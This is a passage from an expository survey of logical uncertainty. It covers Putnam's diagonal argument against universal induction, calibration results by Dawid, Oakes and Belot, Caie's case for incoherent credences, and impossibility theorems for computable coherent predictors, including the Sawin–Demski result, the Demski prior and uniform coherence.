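A year after Putnam's paper, Ray Solomonoff described what looks like the machine Putnam had ruled out. Its simplest version mixes all computable predictors, each of which assigns probabilities to sequences of 0s and 1s. Predictor i starts with a positive weight w(i), and the weights add up to at most 1. After each observation, the mixture multiplies each weight by the probability its predictor gave to what happened, then rescales the weights.

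The mixture gives every sequence at least w(i) times the probability that predictor i gives it, so its total log loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most −log₂ w(i) bits. If a predictor starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 10 bits, however many observations there are.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers this guarantee alongside Putnam's construction. For any computable predictor, the construction yields a computable sequence on which the predictor loses at least one bit at every step. The program that generates the sequence can predict it with no loss. If the mixture were computable, the gap between its loss and that program's would grow without limit on such a sequence. This would contradict the guarantee that the mixture is at least as good as every program, up to a constant, so the mixture cannot be computable.

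Solomonoff and, more rigorously, Leonid Levin tried a way around this that has a precedent in the theory of computation. No program can list exactly the programs that halt on every input, because running the ith program on input i and adding 1 to the result would give a program that halts on every input but differs from every program on the list. If the list may include programs that run forever, this argument fails, since there may be no result to add 1 to. Levin similarly admitted probabilities that a program can only approximate from below, by printing ever larger fractions, and allowed the total probability to be less than 1. This larger class does contain a member that dominates all the others, so the mixture belongs to the class it mixes.

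Sterkenburg argues that the escape fails at the last step. The predicted probability of the next bit is the probability of the sequence with that bit added, divided by the probability of the sequence so far. Approximating both numbers from below does not approximate the quotient from below, because the quotient falls when the denominator rises. If the predictions could be approximated from below, a critic could feed the predictor 1s until the approximation showed a probability above 0.5 for another 1. This would eventually happen, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable and the predictor learns all computable sequences. The critic could then add a 0 and start again, producing a computable sequence on which the predictions never settle. The argument is much the same as the one for Putnam's weaker condition.

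This leaves a computable approximation, in the sense of the earlier sections, whose outputs converge at no known rate. Anyone who uses it must decide when to stop refining and announce a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can make it, nobody has a method for producing predictions. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method, and that every learning procedure people can run favours some patterns over others.

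Defenders sometimes reply that the ideal is still worth approximating. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this reply undermines their answer to another objection. There are infinitely many universal priors, one for each choice of universal machine, and defenders usually justify picking one arbitrarily by saying that the priors' predictions agree in the long run. But no computable approximation has the priors' long-run behaviour, so anyone who answers the uncomputability objection by approximating cannot use this justification.

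Putnam also wanted a degree of confirmation for a language rich enough for all of science, which has to include arithmetic. In such a language, the conflict with computability takes a different form. Mercier and colleagues find that even their most natural weakening of the usual axioms leaves probabilities that can be defined in arithmetic but that no program can compute.

### Dawid and Oakes on the weather

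Statisticians also challenged calibration, apparently from a separate starting point. In 1982 A. P. Dawid considered a forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day after seeing the weather on all earlier days. The forecaster starts from a coherent prior, which is an assignment of probabilities to all possible sequences of weather, and updates it by Bayes' theorem. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid's article, proves that such a forecaster is certain of being calibrated. The forecaster's own prior assigns probability 1 to the share of rainy days approaching 30% among the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast.

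This becomes a problem when the forecasts turn out to be badly calibrated. Suppose it rained on 60% of the days with a forecast of 30%. It would be sensible to raise such forecasts in future, but the prior has already fixed what the forecaster must announce after every possible history, so correcting them would mean giving up coherence. Dawid saw one possible solution, a prior that would be calibrated on every sequence, but he doubted that one existed.

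In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) gave a one-page proof of the claim in the title. In the proof, the chance of rain is a function f(x) of the forecast x, chosen so that f(x) never equals x. Oakes's function adds 1/2 to any forecast up to 1/2 and subtracts any larger forecast from 1, so the chance of rain is 0.8 after a forecast of 0.3 and 0.3 after a forecast of 0.7. If the forecaster announces 0.3 on infinitely many days, the share of those days with rain approaches 0.8. For any other forecast repeated infinitely often, the share of rainy days also approaches a number different from the forecast.

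Every continuous function f from [0, 1] to itself has a point where f(x) = x, and a forecaster who announced that x would be calibrated. A function that prevents calibration therefore has to jump somewhere, and Oakes's jumps at 1/2.

Dawid's comment, in the same issue of the journal, replaced the chances with a deterministic rule under which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Each day's weather is then equivalent to a threshold sentence about that day's forecast, and calibration fails as it did in the example with 200 sentences. If the forecaster is a program, so is the rule for the weather, and a second program could predict every day correctly. Dawid concluded, as Putnam's readers did, that no algorithm for induction is universal.

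The forecaster can be certain of calibration even though such a sequence exists, because the prior gives the sequence probability 0. The prior gives each day's actual weather a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first N days a probability of at most 2⁻ᴺ, which shrinks to zero as N grows. The 1982 theorem holds with probability 1 according to the prior, so the theorem is about what the forecaster believes about the forecasts and doesn't guarantee calibration on sequences that the forecaster has ruled out.

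The statisticians then disagreed about how much these exceptions matter. Belot describes the dispute in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*. Mark Schervish showed, also in 1985, that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many sequences, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which all computable systems fail. He took this to mean that failure is as normal as success. Dawid answered that the sequences that defeat all computable systems must still be sparse in some sense, since every computable Bayesian assigns the set of these sequences probability 0.

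Belot sides against Dawid, using a different measure of size. He sets a weak requirement, calling a system "high-low calibrated" if its average error tends to zero both on the days when it announces 1/2 or more and on the days when it announces less. If it makes either kind of forecast only finitely often, that kind does not count.

Belot's proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. On each turn, the second player makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, and she stops once the average error in one of the two groups is at least 1/4. Whatever the first player does, the error returns to that level infinitely often, so the system is not calibrated on the finished sequence. The second player can therefore always avoid the set of sequences on which the system is calibrated. By a theorem of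 topology, any set she can always avoid is negligible, in the sense that the rational numbers are negligible among the real numbers.

A "typical" sequence in this sense need not be a likely one. The same game shows that the share of snowy days never settles on a typical sequence, yet if a fair coin decides each day, the share settles at 1/2 with probability 1. Belot's result undermines the idea that every reasonable measure makes failures rare, but it gives no estimate of how often they will happen. Belot sees no special problem for a practical statistician. He objects to the view that rationality requires a forecaster to be certain of success.

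All of this concerns forecasters who announce a number that the weather can then depend on. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) recounts Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's result that a forecaster can achieve calibration if allowed to randomise.

### Caie's case for incoherent beliefs

Putnam, Oakes and Dawid assumed coherent probabilities and showed what such probabilities cannot achieve. In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie used the argument against coherence itself. His examples are sentences about a person's credence, or degree of belief, such as the sentence π, which says "my credence in π is below 1/2".

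Garrabrant and colleagues place sentences of this type between two older puzzles, the liar paradox and the unexpected hanging. The liar paradox concerns a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. The unexpected hanging is more similar to these sentences. In it, a judge tells a prisoner that he will be executed on a day when he does not expect it.

The situation can also arise without a specially constructed sentence. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts a story by the philosopher Hilary Greaves about Alice, who is up for promotion. Her insecure boss promotes only people who lack confidence, and Alice cannot fake a lack of confidence, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

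Suppose we judge a person's credences, x in π and y in its negation, by the sum of their squared errors. If x is below 1/2, then π is true and the total is (1 − x)² + y², which is more than 1/4 even when y = 0. If x is 1/2 or more, then π is false and the total is x² + (1 − y)², which has a minimum of 1/4 at x = 1/2 and y = 1. So the most accurate credences anyone can have are 1/2 in π and 1 in its negation.

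These credences add up to 1.5, but coherence requires them to add up to 1. If y = 1 − x, the total error is 2(1 − x)² when x is below 1/2 and 2x² otherwise. The most accurate coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, with a total error of 0.5, twice that of the incoherent pair. Caie inferred that if rational people aim at accuracy, rationality can require them to be incoherent.

This contradicts a well-known argument for coherence, according to which every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate *whatever the truth is*. For credences of 0.5 and 1, the rival is 0.25 and 0.75.

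| Credence in π, in its negation | Total error if π is true | Total error if π is false | What π is if one adopts the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | false |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | true |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | false |

The coherent rival does better in both of the middle columns, as the argument implies. But a person who lowers their credence in π from 0.5 to 0.25 makes π true, which raises their error from 0.25 to 1.125. Caie therefore proposed judging each set of credences only by its error in situations that could occur if the person held those credences.

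Campbell-Moore replied in an article in 2015 and at greater length in the thesis. Part of the reply applies Caie's rule to other examples, where it requires people to have negative credences, to be wrong about their own credences, and to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences. What the rule requires also depends on how one measures error. Caie could accept these consequences as part of taking accuracy seriously, so they don't refute the rule by themselves, but they make it hard to believe that the rule captures what we wanted from accuracy.

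The other part is a different account of what accuracy requires. Caie's rule treats a credence like an act that a person chooses for its effects. Campbell-Moore suggests that people should use their current credences to judge the ones they are considering. Suppose a person has credence 0.3 in π and 0.7 in its negation. She expects the pair 0.5 and 1 to have an error of 0.3 × 1.25 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.55. She expects her present pair to have an error of 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.42, and no other pair does better. So accuracy gives her no reason to become incoherent.

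That works as long as she does not use what she knows about herself. If she knows that her credence in π is 0.3, she can infer that π is true, and her credence should be 1. Once it is 1, π is false and her credence should be 0, which makes π true again. Nobody can be coherent, have a precise credence in π and be certain of what that credence is. Campbell-Moore connects the proposal with a theory in which such revisions continue through an endless series of stages. The theory keeps both classical logic and ordinary probability, but it is unclear which stage is correct.

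Bets cause similar trouble. Suppose someone will buy or sell, at a price equal to her credence, a ticket that pays 1 if π is true. If her credence x is below 1/2, π is true, so a bookmaker buys the ticket from her and she loses 1 − x. If x is 1/2 or more, π is false, so the bookmaker sells her the ticket and she loses x. She loses at least 1/2 whether or not she is coherent. A sure loss usually counts as proof that credences are irrational, but here no credences would avoid it. Campbell-Moore concludes that she should refuse to bet at the odds her credences suggest.

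Others give up the assumption that a person must have one exact credence. One chapter of Campbell-Moore's thesis represents a state of belief by a whole set of probability functions, which makes it easier to interpret sentences like π. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment about them. A logical predictor as usually defined cannot follow either suggestion, because it must output one number.

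For predictors, the choice between Caie and Campbell-Moore depends on how the programs are judged. A designer who compares programs by the loss of each on its own threshold sentence and that sentence's negation is applying Caie's rule, and will pick a program that outputs 0.5 for the sentence and 1 for the negation. If the list of sentences is instead fixed in advance, a program's outputs don't affect which sentences are true, except for any that happen to be about that program. The usual argument for coherence applies to the rest.

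### Which promises no deterministic predictor can keep

A refutation that assumes only that the predictor halts with a number applies to every such predictor, including better ones, though the counterexample changes with the predictor. The loss calculation covered every possible output, so no deterministic predictor can keep its squared error below 1/4 on every decidable sentence at every stage. Nor can any such predictor be calibrated on every computable sequence or meet Putnam's demand that a computable predictor learn every computable pattern.

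Other refutations work only against particular programs. Laplace's rule never learns alternation, but a predictor that also checks for repeating patterns does. The waiting predictor gives the ten possible values of a digit of pi probabilities that add up to 5, a mistake that a program can avoid by giving each value 1/10 until it has computed the digit. To show that a predictor breaks a promise like these, a critic has to study how that predictor works, and will learn little about its competitors.

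Caie's example shows a conflict between coherence and accuracy. At any stage, a program can make its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1 by computing one and subtracting it from 1. It can also reduce the total squared error on λ and its negation to 0.25. It cannot do both, because the error is at least 0.5 whenever the probabilities of λ and its negation add up to 1.

Every deterministic predictor breaks certain promises, but different predictors can break them on different sequences. Each predictor fails on a computable sequence constructed for it, and the program that generates that sequence predicts it without error. So no computable sequence can defeat every computable predictor. Schervish's sequences do defeat every computable predictor, so no program can generate one.

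## Why no computable predictor is fully coherent

A program can easily make its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, but no program that always halts can do this and also give every theorem of PA probability 1. The proof is short and uses a single diagonal sentence. It doesn't apply to predictors that are required to be coherent only in the limit, but related proofs apply if those predictors must also generalise from instances.

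### The short refutation

Suppose a program halts on every sentence φ of PA and outputs a fraction P(φ). Suppose also that P(φ) = 1 for every theorem and P(φ) = 0 for every refutable sentence. On undecidable sentences it may output any fraction at all. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence δ such that

PA proves: δ ↔ P(δ) ≤ 1/2.

If P(δ) is at most 1/2, the record of the program's run gives a proof of this in PA, so PA proves δ. P(δ) then has to be 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is at most 1/2.

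If P(δ) is more than 1/2, PA proves that it is, and so refutes δ. Then P(δ) has to be 0, which contradicts the assumption that it is more than 1/2.

Both cases end in a contradiction, so there is no such program.

The same two cases would rule out any P that gave every theorem a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence at most 1/2, so the proof doesn't need the values 1 and 0. It also doesn't add probabilities or assume that the theorems of PA are true.

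At each stage, a logical predictor puts infinitely many decidable sentences on the wrong side of 1/2. If there were only finitely many, we could write the right answers for them into the program and get one that makes no such mistakes, which is impossible.

Real-valued probabilities do not help either if a program can approximate them to any requested precision. If the program approximates a coherent P(φ) to within 1/8, it returns at least 7/8 for every theorem and at most 1/8 for every refutable sentence. Comparing the result with 1/2 would then separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.

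### Provable and refutable sentences are inseparable

Suppose a program answers "yes" on every theorem of PA, "no" on every refutable sentence, and either "yes" or "no" on each undecidable sentence. Replacing "yes" with 1 and "no" with 0 gives an assignment of the kind we have just ruled out, so no such program exists. Logicians call the set of theorems and the set of refutable sentences recursively inseparable.

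This is stronger than the familiar fact that no program can recognise exactly the theorems of PA. Such a program would also have to answer "no" on undecidable sentences. The task is impossible even without that requirement, because the program must still halt on every sentence. Without its limit on length, the waiting predictor is right about every decidable sentence, but it runs forever on undecidable ones.

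Gödel's theorem follows quickly. If a consistent extension of PA had axioms that a program can recognise and decided every sentence, we could search its proofs until we found either φ or its negation. That search would always halt, and it would separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences. (Inseparability is also behind the later argument against Bayesian updating on proofs.)

Mercier and colleagues go in the opposite direction and derive the impossibility of computable coherence from Gödel's theorem. They use a coherent assignment P to complete PA. They go through all sentences in order and keep either the sentence or its negation, choosing so that the conjunction of everything kept so far has positive probability. At least one choice always works, because the probabilities of the two possible conjunctions add up to the probability of the previous one. If a program can approximate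 P, it can find a choice that works by refining its approximations until one of the two probabilities is clearly above 0. The sentences kept never contradict PA or one another, because coherence gives every contradiction probability 0. The program would therefore produce a complete and consistent extension of PA, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

Unlike the diagonal argument, this proof relies on the addition rule, but it also shows that any coherent assignment contains enough information to complete PA. Conversely, any completion of PA is itself a coherent assignment, with 1 for the sentences in it and 0 for the rest. Finding a coherent assignment is therefore exactly as hard as finding a completion of PA.

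Levin's idea of approximating probabilities only from below does not help here. If a program could print ever larger fractions approaching P(φ) for any sentence φ, it could do the same for the negation of φ. Subtracting the fractions for the negation from 1 gives upper bounds on P(φ). The upper and lower bounds converge to P(φ), so P would be computable.

### What generalising from instances requires

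A computable approximation can still be coherent in the limit, but this does not determine the probability of every universal claim. If PA is consistent, for example, then for each number n, a coherent P gives probability 1 to the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in PA". But it may give the universal claim "PA is consistent" a probability of only 0.9, or 0.1.

Coherence does fix one direction. "For all x, φ(x)" implies "φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)" for every n, so its probability cannot exceed that of any of these finite conjunctions, nor the limit they approach as n grows. Gaifman's condition requires the two to be equal:

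P(for all x, φ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)).

The condition first appeared in Gaifman's 1964 paper. The logicians Dana Scott and Peter Krauss later named it, according to Gaifman and Snir's *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982).

A short calculation shows why anyone would want it. By the definition of conditional probability, after n + 1 confirming instances the probability of the universal claim is

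P(for all x, φ(x)) / P(φ(0) and … and φ(n)).

Suppose the claim starts with probability 0.2 and the probabilities of the finite conjunctions of its instances approach 0.25. Then confidence in the claim climbs towards 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, however many instances are observed. It approaches 1 only if the probabilities of the conjunctions approach 0.2, which is Gaifman's condition. The claim must also start above 0, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0. Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatism to give a consistent sentence probability 0, and they show that less dogmatic assignments are necessarily harder to define.

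*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, proves that a probability assignment can confirm universal hypotheses in general exactly when it satisfies Gaifman's condition and a second condition, which the paper names after Cournot. The second condition requires the hypotheses in question to start with positive probability. These are roughly the hypotheses that could hold in a world where the language has enough names to tell things apart. A Bayesian who wants to learn laws from instances therefore needs Gaifman's condition.

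### Why the condition forces truth on arithmetic

Gaifman's condition is far too strong in arithmetic. Let P be coherent with PA and satisfy this condition, and assume that the theorems of PA are true.

PA correctly decides all sentences that a program can check, such as "17 is prime", so P gives 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones.

P also assigns the correct probability, 1 or 0, to every Π₁ sentence. If the sentence is true, PA proves every instance, so every finite conjunction of instances has probability 1, and Gaifman's condition gives the whole sentence probability 1. If it is false, PA proves that some particular instance is false, so the sentence has probability 0. For example, P assigns the correct probability to Goldbach's conjecture even if PA can neither prove nor refute it.

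The argument extends to Π₂ sentences such as the twin prime conjecture, whose instances have the form "there is a pair of twin primes beyond m". The negation of each instance is a Π₁ sentence, so we already know that P assigns probability 1 to true instances and 0 to false ones. If all instances are true, every finite conjunction of them has probability 1, and so does the conjecture. If one is false, the conjecture implies a sentence with probability 0, so it also has probability 0.

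We can repeat this step for three quantifiers, four, and so on. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with its quantifiers at the front, so P gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, and so there is only one such P.

By Tarski's theorem, this P cannot be defined in arithmetic. If it could, there would be a formula True(x), meaning "P gives x probability 1", that held of exactly the codes of true sentences. The diagonal lemma would then give a sentence L equivalent to "not True(⌜L⌝)". L would be true exactly when True(⌜L⌝) failed, and so exactly when L was false, which is a contradiction.

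P therefore has no computable approximation. If a program's outputs Pₘ(φ) converged to P(φ), we could write "P(φ) = 1" as "for every k there is an N such that Pₘ(φ) > 1 − 1/k for all m ≥ N". Since PA can describe the program, this would be a formula of arithmetic that defines truth.

### What Mercier and colleagues give up

Gaifman and Snir knew about this problem. Their language combines arithmetic with empirical predicates, such as "toss n lands heads". The possible worlds differ in how the tosses land, but all of them contain the same ordinary numbers. Every truth of pure arithmetic therefore has probability 1 from the start, and the assignment as a whole is undefinable. Gaifman and Snir get around this by calling an assignment definable if a formula gives its values on simple combinations of empirical statements, such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 5 lands tails". For a fair coin, this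 combination has probability 1/4, which anyone can compute. Gaifman's condition then determines the assignment's other values.

Mercier and colleagues object that the definable part covers no statements that need arithmetic, although the language was made rich in order to assign probabilities to such statements. They instead trace the problem to two assumptions. The first is that everything true of the ordinary numbers has probability 1, which makes "has probability 1" a definition of arithmetical truth. The second is Gaifman's condition, which has the same effect even if the assignment initially gives probability 1 only to what PA proves.

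They also argue that fixing the domain, so that every object in every world has a name, already entails Gaifman's condition. This is wrong in general. An assignment can give probability 1 to "some toss lands heads" and, for every n, probability 0 to "one of the first n tosses lands heads". Any finite number of these judgments hold together in some sequence of tosses, so a standard theorem extends them to an assignment on all sentences that respects the addition rule and gives probability 1 to whatever holds in every world. This assignment violates Gaifman's condition. The lemma the proof takes from Gaifman and Snir applies only to assignments that already satisfy the condition. The mistake matters little, because either assumption leads to undefinability by itself, so both must be dropped to avoid it.

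If we replace truth with provability in PA and drop Gaifman's condition, only ordinary coherence remains, and Mercier and colleagues show that some coherent assignments are computable in the limit. To construct one, we go through the sentences in order, accepting each one if it is consistent with PA and everything accepted before, and accepting its negation otherwise. No program can decide consistency, but a program can assume that a sentence is consistent until it finds a contradiction, and then revise. There are 2ᵏ combinations of answers for the first k sentences, and the program never returns to a combination it has abandoned, so it changes these answers at most 2ᵏ − 1 times.

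The result is a complete theory, in which every sentence has probability 1 or 0. Conditioning never changes such probabilities, so Mercier and colleagues mix several theories to make learning possible. For example, we could build one theory from PA plus "toss 1 lands heads" and another from PA plus "toss 1 lands tails", and give each a weight of 1/2. Seeing heads then removes the second theory and can change the probabilities of other sentences.

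Mercier and colleagues still consider convergence in the limit useless in practice, because its rate is unknown and nobody can tell whether the current output is too high or too low. Conditional probabilities have the same defect, since each is a ratio of two such limits. They argue that statisticians, who also rely on limit theorems, usually know how fast their estimates converge and would not trust them otherwise. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring less than coherence, for instance only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" should be certain of B.

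Their complaint has less force against a predictor that also has to meet conditions while it is still running, such as uniform coherence.

### Certainty about Π₁ sentences only

Gaifman's condition leads to undefinability because it applies to sentences with any number of quantifiers. Perhaps a restricted version would be harmless.

Hutter and Abram Demski discussed this in July 2013, in a mailing-list thread that Laurent (2013) opened under the title *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*. Demski had considered adding a similar condition to his own prior, the Demski prior. In the thread, he gave the argument by induction on quantifiers and concluded that the condition seemed useless for modelling uncertainty about mathematics. Hutter replied that the prior modelled induction, not doubt about unprovable statements. He added that someone unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2 could treat the Peano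 axioms themselves as universal hypotheses and use facts of arithmetic as data. He regarded the prior as an uncomputable gold standard, like Solomonoff's, and thought that practical approximations should preserve the condition at least for hypotheses of practical interest.

The comparison with Solomonoff is weaker than it sounds, as Hutter partly conceded, because a program can converge to Solomonoff's predictions, but no program's outputs converge to an assignment that satisfies the full condition. Falling back on a limited class of hypotheses is more promising. The obvious class to try is the Π₁ sentences, and the predictor's probability for every true Π₁ sentence would have to converge to 1.

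Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out for any computable predictor that is coherent in the limit. We can prove their result by applying the short refutation one level up.

Suppose the outputs Pₘ(φ) of a computable predictor converge to a coherent P that gives probability 1 to every true Π₁ sentence. Then P also gives probability 1 to everything that follows from PA together with the true Π₁ sentences. Say that the predictor has settled on φ at stage m if no later output differs from Pₘ(φ) by more than 1/8. This is a Π₁ sentence, because a single later output could refute it. If it is false, PA refutes it by computing such an output. So PA and the true Π₁ sentences together prove which stage is the first settled one. Now let γ be equivalent to "at the first stage where the predictor has settled on γ, it gives γ at most 1/2".

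If the output at that stage is at most 1/2, then γ follows from PA and the true Π₁ sentences, so the limit must be 1. But every later output is within 1/8 of that one, so the limit is at most 5/8, which is a contradiction. If the output is above 1/2, then the negation of γ follows instead and the limit must be 0, but it is at least 3/8, which is again a contradiction.

### The result of Sawin and Demski

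A designer could keep certainty about Π₁ sentences and require much less than full coherence. Will Sawin, then at Princeton, and Demski studied this case at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their technical report in 2014. According to MIRI's *New report*, a computable scheme that assigns certainty to true Π₁ sentences and has "some plausible coherence properties" must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences.

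Three conditions are enough to prove this:

- a program computes Pₘ(φ) for every stage m and sentence φ, and its outputs converge to a limit P(φ);
- P(φ) = 1 for every true Π₁ sentence φ;
- if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ) + P(ψ) is at most 1.

The third is only a small part of coherence. It does not even require P to give theorems probability 1 or to make the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add to 1.

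Let β be a diagonal sentence equivalent to "for every N there is a stage m ≥ N at which the predictor gives β a probability of at most 1%". A program can check the predictor's output at any given stage, so β is a Π₂ sentence.

Suppose β is false. Then for some N, the predictor assigns β a probability above 1% at every stage from N on. Let π be the sentence that states this for that particular N. It is a true Π₁ sentence, so P(π) = 1. PA proves that π and β are not both true, so the third condition gives P(β) = 0. But the predictor's outputs for β can't converge to 0, because they stay above 1% from stage N on.

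So β is true, which means the predictor's output on β is at most 1% at infinitely many stages. Since the outputs converge, their limit is at most 1%.

Any other positive fraction would work in place of 1%. We can also make the limit 0 with a single sentence, "for every k there is a stage m ≥ k at which the predictor gives this sentence a probability below 1/k". If it were false, then for some k the outputs would stay at or above 1/k from stage k on, and the same contradiction would follow. So the sentence is true, and its limiting probability is 0.

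Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result in this stronger form, as a conflict with non-dogmatism. Non-dogmatism here has to mean never giving a true sentence probability 0, because a predictor that is certain of all true Π₁ sentences is already certain of some that PA cannot prove.

Some predictors meet the three conditions, if the theorems of PA are true. A crude example outputs 1 on a Π₁ sentence until it finds a counterexample, and 0 on every other sentence until it finds a proof. In the limit it gives 1 only to truths, so two sentences that exclude each other never both get 1. But it gives the twin prime conjecture 0 forever unless PA proves the conjecture. A better design can treat many Π₂ sentences more sensibly, but the theorem shows it can't do so for all of them.

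### How a learner is led astray

Every instance of β is true and easy to confirm. For each N, we can run the predictor until it gives β a probability of at most 1% at some stage from N on, and the record of that run is a proof. Every finite conjunction of instances is therefore also a theorem. A learner that treated Π₂ sentences as it treats Π₁ sentences would become certain of β, but the predictor's probability for β converges to at most 1%.

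Suppose a learner gives β a probability of 30%. As long as it does so, no new stage with an output of 1% or less appears, and the Π₁ claim "from now on, there will be no such stage" collects one confirmation after another. If there really were no further stage, the claim would be true and the learner would have to become certain of it, which would push the probability of β towards 0. So at some point the learner lowers that probability to 1% or below, which produces the next instance of β and refutes the Π₁ claim. If it then raised the probability again, the same thing would happen again, and it cannot keep doing this forever because its probabilities have to converge.

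Ordinary Π₂ sentences involve the same two kinds of evidence. A new pair of twin primes supports the claim that there are infinitely many, and a long gap supports the claim that there are no more. But where the next pair occurs doesn't depend on the learner's confidence. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a predictor of this kind must end up assigning a low probability to the twin prime conjecture, although it may, as the crude predictor shows.

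Favouring short sentences, as Solomonoff-style priors do, would not help because β can be short. It contains only the predictor's source code and a fixed amount of text around it.

PA also cannot prove that such a predictor satisfies the three conditions, at least if the predictor gives every theorem probability 1. If PA could prove this, the argument above would go through in PA, so PA would prove β. The predictor would then have to give β probability 1, but the limit is at most 1%.

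The logical inductor avoids these results because its probabilities need not converge to 1 on true Π₁ sentences. Its probability for any sentence that its axioms leave undecided converges to a number below 1. If the axioms are those of PA, this holds for "PA is consistent", however many confirming cases the inductor has checked.

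## Testing the Demski prior, the Benford learner and uniform coherence

A program can be coherent in the limit. Between 2012 and 2016, a small group of researchers, most of them connected with MIRI, looked for stronger requirements that a program could also meet. They used diagonal sentences as one test, but most of the problems they found came from sentences that are not about the predictor.

### The Demski prior

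Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), builds a complete theory by drawing sentences at random. Starting from PA, the process is as follows.

1. Take the axioms of PA.
2. Draw a random sentence from a simple grammar that makes short sentences more likely than long ones. (Naming a variable v₁₂ instead of v₁, for example, makes a sentence 11 times less likely.)
3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
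4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

The prior probability of φ is the chance that the process eventually keeps φ. Every sentence eventually comes up, and the process keeps a theorem when it does, because a theorem never contradicts the sentences already kept. Theorems therefore have probability 1. If θ is undecidable, the process eventually keeps exactly one of θ and its negation, so their probabilities add to 1.

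Step 3 requires deciding consistency, which no program can do. Demski's approximation spends a limited time t searching for a contradiction and undoes the last draw if it finds one. Each run stops when it has kept either φ or its negation, and the next run uses a larger t. Undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows, so the share of runs that end with φ converges to the prior probability of φ.

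While a theorem's proof is still too long to find, the approximation treats the theorem like any undecidable sentence. Demski saw this as an advantage because confidence in a "for all x" sentence would then tend to rise with each confirming case. However, he could not make this claim precise without further assumptions.

Coherence in the limit does not guarantee even that much. Let κₙ be the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most Ack(n, n) symbols". If PA is consistent, every κₙ is a theorem, since PA can check every text up to that length. Take any predictor that is coherent in the limit and, at each stage n, change only its probability for κₙ, setting it to 0. Each sentence is affected at no more than one stage, so all the limits stay the same. The new predictor is still coherent in the limit, but at every stage n it is wrongly certain that κₙ is false.

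Paul Christiano found a different problem with the Demski prior, and Hahn wrote it up after a MIRI workshop in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (2013). Suppose 10^100 sentences φ(1), φ(2), ... have no logical connection with one another, and we learn that exactly 90% of them are true. Each should then have a probability of about 0.9. But the process in effect tosses a fair coin for each sentence when it first comes up. After about 2 × 10^99 tosses, it has made 10^99 sentences false, which is the most the statistic allows, so it has to make the rest true. If the sentences came up in a random order, each would be true with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. However, sentences with short names tend to come up first, so φ(1) gets a probability of about 0.5, as does φ(c) for any huge number c that has a short formula.

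Hahn's calculation treats the statistic as an axiom from the start. Updating by Bayes' theorem would mean running the process without the statistic and then discarding the theories in which it is false, and this can give a different answer.

### Uniform coherence

Any program that searches through all proofs is eventually right about each decidable sentence. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant's series of posts from 2015, therefore judges predictors on sequences, so that a predictor faces harder sentences as it gets more time. On 14 August 2015 the series proposed uniform coherence, which applies this idea to the rules of coherence. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, state it as three axioms:

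- Pₙ(⊥) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1;
- Pₙ(φₙ) converges whenever a program can write down φ₁, φ₂, … quickly and PA proves φₙ → φₙ₊₁ for every n;
- Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 whenever a program can write down the three sequences quickly and PA proves, for every n, that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

"Quickly" means that the nth sentence appears within a time polynomial in n. The name later changed to inductive coherence.

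The third axiom applies to theorems whose proofs are too long to find. Take the sequence κₙ and two copies of ⊥. PA proves that exactly one of the three, κₙ, is true, so Pₙ(κₙ) + 2Pₙ(⊥) tends to 1. Since Pₙ(⊥) tends to 0, Pₙ(κₙ) tends to 1. The altered predictor that gives every κₙ probability 0 is therefore not uniformly coherent. The same argument works for any sequence of theorems that a program can generate quickly.

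A commenter on the first post took this to mean that the predictor must become certain of every true "for all n" sentence, which would bring back the problems with Π₁ sentences. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* replied that it need not. Pₙ(κₙ) has to tend to 1, but the probability of the single sentence "PA is consistent", which implies every κₙ, can stay well below 1 forever.

Uniform coherence implies coherence in the limit, which we can show by applying the axioms to constant sequences, where a program writes the same sentence repeatedly. The third axiom also extends from three sentences to any fixed number. For example, the sum of the probabilities for the ten possible values of the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi must tend to 1 as n grows. But the axioms do not determine how to divide the total among the ten digits.

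### Drawing programs instead of sentences

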